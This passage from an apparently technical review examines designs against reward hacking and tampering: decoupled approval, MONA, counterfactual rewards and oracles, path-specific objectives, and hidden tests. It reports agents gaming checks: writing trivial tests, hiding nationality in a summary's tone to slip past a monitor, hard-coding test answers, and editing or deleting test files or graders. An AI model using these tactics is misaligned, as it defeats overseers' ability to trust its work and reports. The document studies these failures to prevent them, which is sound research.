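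The decoupled agents also used a lot of feedback, with a query at each of roughly 100 million training steps. A person giving one judgement a second, day and night, would need more than three years to answer them all. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier systems that used far less, learning the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But those systems weren't decoupled, so their trainers could score what the agent was actually doing.

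Larger actions would reduce the number of judgements and make each one more natural. It is easier to say whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should apply a certain voltage to a motor. But Kumar et al. and Uesato et al. both observe that a single large action can set off a long sequence of small ones that ends in tampering. The agent then no longer has to come across a block by chance, because one action can cover the whole trip to it. Training one step at a time then gives little protection, so preventing tampering depends more on decoupling.

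At the extreme, decoupled approval could treat a whole episode as one action. The policy would sample two complete attempts at the leap-year task, carry out one and ask the supervisor about the other. But a coding agent chooses each command after reading the previous command's output, so the second attempt doesn't exist until somebody runs it. The supervisor would have at most a plan to evaluate and no repaired program to inspect.

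A designer could run the second attempt in its own copy of the workspace. This would produce finished work to grade but use about twice as much computation, and the second attempt could interfere with its own grading, which is the original problem. Preventing that requires a grader the second attempt cannot reach, and a designer who has one could have used it on the first attempt.

Decoupling single steps within an episode looks more practical for language models. The model would propose two next commands independently, the system would run one, and a person or another model would score the other. This would roughly double the number of proposals and add a judgement at every step. The algorithm allows this, but nobody seems to have published a test of it.

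### MONA

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent reward hacking, a broad term for earning high reward in ways the designers would not want, which includes both tampering and exploiting weak tests. At each step the agent maximises

I(s, a) + A(s, a),

where I is any reward that action a earns immediately in state s, and A is the supervisor's approval. Because rewards from later steps do not flow back to earlier ones, the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack unless the supervisor happens to approve of the preparation itself.

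MONA drops decoupling, so the supervisor scores the action the agent takes rather than an alternative it did not take. The supervisor still has to judge that action by its expected results, because the approval must not depend on how the action turns out.

The agent can still outperform its supervisor. Suppose A is exactly the reward that an expert would collect from the next state onward. Then I + A is the value of taking action a and letting the expert act from then on. The expert's own choice is one of the available actions, so the action with the highest I + A is at least as good as that choice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses this way in every state collects at least as much reward as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match it. The proof assumes that the approval is exactly right.

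"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage, and the reward for the code was mainly the share of the tests it passed. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote tests.

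After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs, MONA earned less training reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

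In the 2025 AXRP interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran the experiment with ratings based on correctness alone. In that case, Lindner expected trivial tests to score about as well as good ones, so the result would depend on the model's initial tendencies. Although MONA removed a reason to write bad tests, it relied on the rater to favour good ones.

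In the second setting, the model summarised a made-up loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised the summary for any mention of the applicant's nationality. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

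MONA reached roughly that limit, and ordinary training exceeded it. Both agents' average penalties from the monitor were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used the tone to decide. The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone.

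The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so an agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for a neural-network version, taken from the original team's published data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. The approval came from a policy that the researchers had trained to push in only one box, so, as in REALab, the right behaviour was already built into the supervisor.

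### When the supervisor looks at outcomes

A supervisor who finds it hard to predict outcomes will be tempted to observe them instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on observed outcomes in the loan task. A frozen model, one that no longer learned, made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. They describe this setup as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent being trained doesn't finish the episode that its feedback comes from.

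Hacking returned when the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality, even though the model had not been told it. This is also a problem for running a second copy to get finished work, because the agent can learn to steer the copy if the copy continues from something the agent has produced.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. A supervisor's own prediction of how useful a step will be is among the safest. At the other end, the supervisor actually runs the whole episode and scores the step by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market lies in between. Its traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the supervisor would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

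Filan generalised this in the interview. Supervisors have no reason to approve a step if they don't foresee that it will lead to high reward, and they will disapprove if they foresee both the reward and the trick behind it. The danger is that they foresee the reward but miss the trick. Lindner agreed, but thought this was less likely than either of the other two cases when people make the predictions themselves. None of the three experiments measured how often it happens with human supervisors.

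### What poor foresight costs

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and varied the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward. One step was enough when the approval was accurate, but when it was very noisy, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to push in any box. Looking further ahead compensated for the errors, but an agent that looked far enough ahead discovered that it could block the camera. Lindner put the safe range with noisy approval at roughly 5 to 15 steps. The range shrinks as the approval gets worse, because the agent needs more steps to overcome the errors while the hack still takes the same number of steps.

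Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test. They are unlikely to favour the sequence of moves that leads to a hack, whereas a person's errors may be systematic. If a supervisor consistently approves of an action that also helps set up a hack, training will reinforce that action whenever it occurs.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real project would have. One simple model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. Heath points out that an agent which fails at everything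 has no opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking may reflect too little training. The model that predicted hacking also had to learn from examples of it, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise the hack.

Even a supervisor with good foresight can reject a good action. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first took it for a mistake, so a supervisor who scored moves by foresight would probably not have approved it. MONA gives up some brilliant strategies along with the harmful ones because the supervisor understands neither. Lindner also thought that collecting approval would probably take more resources than MONA saves by not passing rewards back through long episodes. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the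 systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and correcting bad behaviour would be enough. Lindner regretted that the team had not managed a realistic demonstration, and Heath's study a year later used the same small grid.

MONA also does not stop an agent from gaming its reward within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, which takes no preparation in an earlier step. A penalty on long programs limited this. More generally, Lindner proposes choosing the longest step within which the model could not do irreversible harm, and making the supervisor better at judging steps of that length. For a research agent that might work for a day, Lindner suggested judging its approach after an hour. The leap-year repair takes half an hour, so it would fit within one such step, and MONA would not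 remove the incentive to edit the tests.

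## Can reward be based on what would have happened without the agent's influence?

A designer can base reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence if they specify what the agent would have done instead and the system can observe or estimate the result. Decoupled approval changes which action the supervisor judges, whereas counterfactual designs still judge what the agent actually does. These designs replace something the agent could have influenced, such as the user's criteria or the outcome being forecast, with what it would have been without that influence.

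### Keeping today's criteria

The simplest way to stop an agent from benefiting from changed criteria is to ignore the change. In current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the predicted outcome by the criteria in force now. Changing the criteria later therefore doesn't raise a plan's score.

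The method does not specify whether the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow the later criteria. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent is rewarded for rocks until it meets the user, who corrects the criteria. An agent that takes the correction into account avoids the user and gathers rocks, because after the correction it would stop collecting them. An agent that plans as if its present criteria will always apply has no reason to avoid the user or to change the values itself. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

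This second agent accepts corrections because it does not plan for them, which also means it cannot prepare for them. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, once corrected, have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. A counterfactual reward function is meant to let the agent anticipate corrections without giving it a reason to influence them.

### The criteria the user would have held

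The designers first choose a safe policy, a fixed course of action that should not influence the user's judgement. The agent's reward then measures how well the actual outcome meets the criteria the user would have held if the agent had followed the safe policy.

One can picture this as two copies of the episode side by side, starting from the same state and with the same user. In the actual copy, the agent's actions change the world and may also change the criteria. In the other copy, the safe policy chooses the actions and the criteria develop accordingly. The reward takes the state of the world from the actual copy and the criteria from the other:

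reward at step t = R(S(t); Θ̃(t)),

where S(t) is the actual state and Θ̃(t) stands for the criteria that would have been in force under the safe policy. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to Θ̃(t), because the agent's actions belong to the other copy.

In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then have set diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. Suppose the agent instead sets both values to +1 and pushes one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. The altered rule gives a reward of 3, but the counterfactual reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Pushing in only the diamond would earn 1. In a simpler case, the criteria are test files and the safe policy leaves them alone. The counterfactual criteria are then the original files, so restoring a clean copy before grading is enough to apply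 them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that such an agent has only one remaining reason to influence the actual criteria, which is to learn more about the counterfactual ones. In the diagram, every path from the actual criteria to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, so the actual criteria matter to it only as information. The argument needs three assumptions:

- The criteria do not affect the world directly. This would fail if other people could inspect them and decide on that basis whether to cooperate with the agent.
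- The criteria carry no information about how the world works.
- The criteria score the state of the world and not the criteria themselves.

The agent still has an incentive to learn what the user would have said. This is often welcome, since the agent may ask the user. But it might also interrogate the user by force, because the argument rules out only an incentive to change the answer.

The agent never observes the second copy, so it has to infer what happens there. In the published procedure, it predicts how a plan would unfold, including any changes to the criteria, and infers what the user intends. It then simulates the safe policy with a user who has those intentions, and scores the plan by the criteria that result from the simulation. Repeating this for every plan it considers, preferably many times each, can take a lot of computation. The simulation is reliable only if the user's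 corrections follow the same patterns in both copies. An agent that has only seen people correct it while it was making a mistake may poorly predict how they would treat a robot that stands still.

Counterfactual criteria also don't address false evidence, because something still has to observe the actual state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss addressing this problem by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens still needs to track the real diamonds to predict what it will see later, so its beliefs can be accurate even when its camera view is not. However, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and an agent could get more reward by having beliefs that the function misinterprets.

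### Learning the criteria or choosing them

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if the criteria it arrives at depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Reward is easier to get as a banker. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either of them reveals a fact. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by deciding which parent to ask. A learning process is riggable if the agent can push it towards easier criteria in this way.

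An agent can still manipulate its reward even if it cannot shift the odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will always make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

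Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody writes down and puts in an envelope during the next hour. The agent can write that reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what people would have written.

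The researchers tested this on a small grid representing the child's choice. Money lies one square north of the start and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away and the mother is two squares away. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent used the criteria it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whose answer the researchers treated as correct.

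| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | asks the mother | 5.0 |

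In the first two cases, both agents can learn in advance what the parents will say, but the ordinary learner's criteria change only when it hears an answer. In the first case, it therefore makes a pointless trip to have the mother say "banker". In the second, it avoids both parents because its criteria remain an even mixture of the two careers until it asks, and under that mixture the money counts for 5.

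These results show that a learner can behave oddly when its actions help determine its own criteria. They don't test whether the safe policy was a good choice, because the correct answer was defined as the one that policy would have produced. If the father had been the better judge, the counterfactual agent would have been consistently wrong.

### When the user has a change of mind

The safe policy also determines which of the user's changes of mind the agent takes into account. Suppose a user looks at the repaired leap-year program and realises that the company needs its accounting calendar instead. If the safe policy would have left the program broken, the user might never have realised this, so an agent with counterfactual criteria may keep working on the old request. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have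 made under the safe policy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the wider problem of people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI system they use. Scoring all outcomes by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have questioned.

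Scoring by the preferences the client would have developed without the chatbot allows for that sort of growth. But it gives the chatbot no credit for improving the client's preferences, and such improvement is the main reason to use a therapist or a tutor.

Rewards based on what a person would have wanted without the agent's influence can also still encourage the agent to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Without an assistant, he would keep this ambition but never act on it. An assistant could motivate him to write, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it. Because his preferences without the assistant favour poetry, an assistant scored by them would do best by pushing him into it and keeping him there, however miserable he became.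 The assistant gets no reward for changing Derek's preferences in itself, but the plan that scores best still changes them.

The same paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One forbids any change to the natural course of the user's preferences, which in most of the examples means the system can only do nothing. Another permits influence if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the user could come to have. A person's earlier and later preferences may conflict so strongly that this objective also permits only inaction.

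One reply is to let the user replace the procedure for working out the criteria. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose an agent that uses counterfactual criteria but plans as if this procedure will never change. The agent then has no reason to resist if the user switches to a simpler procedure, such as following the current criteria. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The combined design meets this objection only if training produces an agent that leaves future modifications out of its plans.

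### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle setup occasionally creates a situation without the agent's influence, so that situation does not have to be simulated. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still change what happens. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction could bankrupt the company, and the system would then receive full reward for its accuracy.

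Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the following procedure:

1. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. They call hiding it an erasure.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle's episode ends with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
4. In the rare case of an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.

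If F is the outcome, o the answer and E the erasure, the reward is

R = I(E) · S(F, o),

where I(E) is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score. With a score of −(F − o)², the expected reward is

−P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (mean of F given E − o)²].

The variance does not depend on o, because nobody has read the answer, and P(E) only scales the result. The best answer is therefore the average outcome when nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers earns the oracle nothing, since it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the scheme for the worst case, in which some answer would persuade people to release a dangerous system.

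The following numbers are the author's own. Suppose a quantity averages 50 if nobody reads the forecast, and 50 + 0.5o if people read a forecast of o. An ordinary forecaster, scored on forecasts that people read, is wrong on average by 50 + 0.5o − o = 50 − 0.5o, which is zero at o = 100. It can approach 100 without planning to, by forecasting the previous average outcome each time. If it starts at 50, the outcome averages 75, and if it then forecasts 75, the outcome averages 87.5, and so on. The counterfactual oracle learns only from unread forecasts and settles on 50. When people read that forecast, the outcome averages 75, so the oracle is wrong by 25 on average.

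Sometimes 50 is the more useful figure, because someone deciding whether to act on a warning wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. But a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to correct for the forecast's effect, and publishing that correction would change the outcome again.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 if the prediction went unread therefore made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero during training, but its error on the predictions people read did not.

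### What hidden answers cost

The oracle learns nothing from the answers people use, so at an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored answers. If individual outcomes in the author's example had a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 of them would have a standard error of 2, compared with 0.2 for all 10,000. Raising the rate to 10% would yield ten times as many scored answers, but one questioner in ten would get no answer. Feedback may also be slow, since a forecast for three months ahead takes three months to score.

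Each question must also have an outcome that the automatic system can measure when nobody has seen the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone still tests the treatment after the answer is erased, without the advice they wanted.

The random draw is simple to set up. Dai (2019) makes this point in the title of a post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Supervised learning trains a system on examples with known answers, and "online" means the training continues while people use the system. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar arrangement, in which people label a random sample of a system's decisions, chosen only after the system has made them. This keeps the training examples similar to the cases the system currently handles. The arrangement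 also resembles the occasional scoring in Christiano's 2016 procedure for approval-directed agents.

Keeping the answers hidden is harder. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect people whose answer is erased to ask again, perhaps in different words. They would then read a similar answer, which would influence the outcome used to score the hidden one. Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw this and ruled out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, but the rule works only if people give up answers they want.

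Two organisations with separate oracles could break the rule without knowing it. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle learns from cases in which its own answer was hidden and people read the other's. In the author's example, if readers respond to whichever forecast they see, the two oracles learn

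o₁ = 50 + 0.5o₂ and o₂ = 50 + 0.5o₁.

The only solution is 100 for both, which is the self-fulfilling forecast the design was meant to prevent. Hiding both answers on the same occasions would fix this, but the organisations would have to coordinate.

Designers could instead ask for a forecast of a world without an oracle. Rubi and Johannes object that people in such a world would want to build one, and that a world where nobody could build one would be too different from ours for many purposes. Designers also can't use a random draw to create such a world for training. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining that a simple system with fixed predictions has replaced the oracle, which keeps the imagined world closer to the real one.

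Finally, an erasure removes human readers but leaves the automatic scorer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume nothing can manipulate. This limits how much the design can help with a coding agent. The grader in the leap-year task is already a program, and the agent tampers with it directly, without persuading anyone. Hiding the repaired code from people would not prevent any of this tampering.

### Ignoring a delicate part of the world

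*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a general recipe for such designs. The system builds a model that deliberately differs from the real world, finds the best action in the model, and takes that action in the real world. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change the model in one respect, so that a chosen part of the world does not respond to the agent.

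They call this part delicate. It is hard to write a good reward for, and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. A person's political opinions are an example, because few people would want an engineer to specify the right ones. The program that computes the reward is another, since a modified version might not penalise the modification. If a is the action under consideration and ā a default action, the agent maximises

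U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is the delicate part as it would have been after the default action. The action can still earn reward through its effects on the rest of the world. The name "path-specific" refers to this, because the objective counts only the effects that travel along permitted paths in the causal diagram.

In one example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can knock them into the river.

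| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its present value when computing the reward. If the person is on the path, barging and then taking the short path now scores 0, because they compute the reward as if the person had not moved. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it. A designer could instead penalise barging, and a penalty of 11 would reduce the ordinary agent's total to −1. But the designer would have to foresee barging and set a penalty for it, and the path-specific objective requires neither.

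The agent still responds to changes it did not try to cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the present value becomes "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. In one version, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step and sometimes barged by accident. It then took the open path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. Counting the penalty of 11 for each barge, the average was 0.9. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

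The crudest way to set Z(ā) is to hold the delicate part fixed, which works best if that part would not have changed much anyway. A designer who knows how it usually changes can instead use a rule that describes those changes. The most principled method is to simulate how the delicate part would change under a trustworthy policy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier designs fit this scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the criteria fixed, and counterfactual reward functions simulate a safe policy. Decoupled approval also simulates a policy, but the policy is the agent's own, and the query action is a second sample from it.

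All three methods remove the incentive even if the estimate of Z(ā) is wrong, so long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. But a wrong estimate can still make the agent choose badly, and experiments in the real world generally cannot correct it. Beyond a single time step, the objective depends on what would happen if everything except the delicate part responded to the action, and no experiment produces that combination. For example, if watching cookery videos always changes both what people know about cooking and how much they like it, there is no record of what they would click on with the new knowledge and the old tastes. A programmer can set the tastes back in a simulator, but elsewhere the estimate depends on assumptions about cause and effect.

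### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, that the delicate part must be stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens at once under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They point out that earlier designs, including decoupled approval and counterfactual reward, implicitly rely on the same condition.

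One experiment simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable. A path-specific version of this selection treated tastes as delicate, so it chose the winners by how well they would have done if tastes had not responded to them. It did not treat users' loyalty to the service as delicate, because a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

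Over 100 runs, all three ways of filling in the delicate part slowed the drift in tastes. They did not noticeably reduce accuracy or affect loyalty, and they added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes kept drifting. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because people saw more of what they already liked.

A recommender with no incentive to change its users can therefore still change them systematically. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A system that only tries to match the user's present interests will recommend that content, as a manipulative system would. Proving that something is stable is much harder than finding one example that shows it is unstable, because it requires considering everything the agent might do for other reasons. They think stability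 is a more reasonable assumption for things that engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes the reward.

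## How much protection do hidden tests give?

Hidden tests stop an agent from fitting its answer to known cases. By themselves, they don't protect the program that runs them or the report it produces. Wrong work can still pass if the tests are few, easy to guess or too similar, and correct work can fail if they require details that nobody told the agent about.

### What hiding a test does

If an agent can read the leap-year tests, it can write code that is right only for the years they check. Hiding the tests forces it to work from the description, and the most reliable way to pass unknown cases is to write code that works for all of them.

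Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report an extreme case of fitting to visible tests. Their benchmark asks coding agents to build 30 large programs from scratch, including a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run. For the compiler task, one agent stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it kept the version with the best visible score, but it would have kept the real compiler if it had used the hidden score.

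Hidden tests don't protect against an agent that can alter the program running them, because it doesn't need to know what the tests contain. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of 731 programming tasks with hidden tests. The original software graded each attempt in the environment the agent had just used, so a scripted agent that repaired nothing could get full marks by replacing a program that the grading relied on. Preventing this requires a grader separate from the agent's environment.

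### Unseen, unpredictable and thorough

An agent may be able to predict a test it has never seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repair tasks from public Python projects. The hidden tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a new option called "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced this option. It had evidently learned this in training, since the projects and their release notes are public.

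Random inputs help only if the agent cannot reproduce or recognise them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), one accepted repair recognised the tests' seeds (the starting numbers that determine a sequence of random values) and returned answers from a table.

Tests can also be secret and unpredictable but miss important cases. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Django must pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 repairs that don't convert other kinds of password to text. The agents that wrote these repairs may never have tried to game the test, and keeping it secret made no difference because it didn't cover the case they got wrong.

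More tests of the same kind may not close such a gap. In SpecBench, the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests combine them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it could not group the rows of a joined table. More single-feature tests, even hidden ones, would probably have missed this. Zhao and colleagues found that failures to combine features were much more common than deliberate exploits.

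### How many tests are enough?

The calculations in this subsection are the author's own. Suppose a solution is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, and the grader draws n hidden tests independently from those inputs. The solution passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs the solution gets wrong | Passes 10 tests | Passes 60 tests | Passes 300 tests |
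|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% | 5% |

If a wrong program fails a randomly chosen hidden test with probability p, the grader needs about 3/p tests to keep the chance of accepting it at 5%. A handful of tests is enough to expose a program that works only for a few known cases, but a nearly correct program can pass dozens.

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare errors. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gets three years in every 400 wrong, including 1900 and 2100 but not 2000. It would pass 60 tests on random years 64% of the time, whereas a single test of 1900 would catch it. But 1900 is an obvious choice, and an agent could make an exception for that year and still get 2100 wrong. Designers can make the tests relevant and hard to predict by choosing century years at random. Three in four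 century years expose the original error, so five such tests would miss it about once in a thousand times.

The formula gives the probability before anyone has chosen the tests. If training then uses the same tests throughout, a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes such persistent errors from random ones, which tend to average out over many attempts. Drawing new tests for every episode would make the errors less persistent and make it harder for a policy to learn the hidden answers over many attempts, but the grader would then need a trustworthy way to work out the right answer to each new test.

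### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is the most direct study of hidden tests as a way to catch cheating. It uses 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent had ten minutes in a workspace where it could read and change the problem, a file for its solution, the remaining test cases and the script that ran them.

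The study tested three commercial coding agents with models from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contained cases that contradicted the problem statement. The table gives percentages for the other 145 problems and counts for the nine ambiguous ones.

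| Outcome | Codex, 145 clear | Claude Code, 145 clear | Gemini CLI, 145 clear | Codex, 9 ambiguous | Claude Code, 9 ambiguous | Gemini CLI, 9 ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Answers written into the code | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Test files changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
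| Partial solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Test files deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A partial solution might, for example, solve small cases properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues treat this as misbehaviour but not as outright reward hacking. Gemini seems to have been tidying up when it deleted the files, since it did so only after its correct solution had passed.

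The next table shows how the solutions to the 145 clear problems did on the visible and hidden tests. "Cheating" means writing in answers or changing the tests, and "other" covers partial solutions and deleted files.

| Agent | Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | honest | 77.2% | 0.7% | 20.7% |
| Codex | cheating | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
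| Codex | other | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | honest | 42.1% | 1.4% | 33.8% |
| Claude Code | cheating | 0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Code | other | 2.1% | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| Gemini CLI | honest | 58.7% | 0.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini CLI | cheating | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | other | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages represent only nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Two had answers written into the code, and three were partial solutions. The other four were honest attempts that each failed a single hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case.

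Three more partial solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every test. The hidden tests therefore caught five of the eight written-in or partial solutions that had passed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues attribute the three misses to a poor spread of test cases. They had drawn the hidden cases at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets were likely to have the same gaps. The only cheating solution to pass every test came from Gemini, which had changed the test script but whose program was correct anyway.

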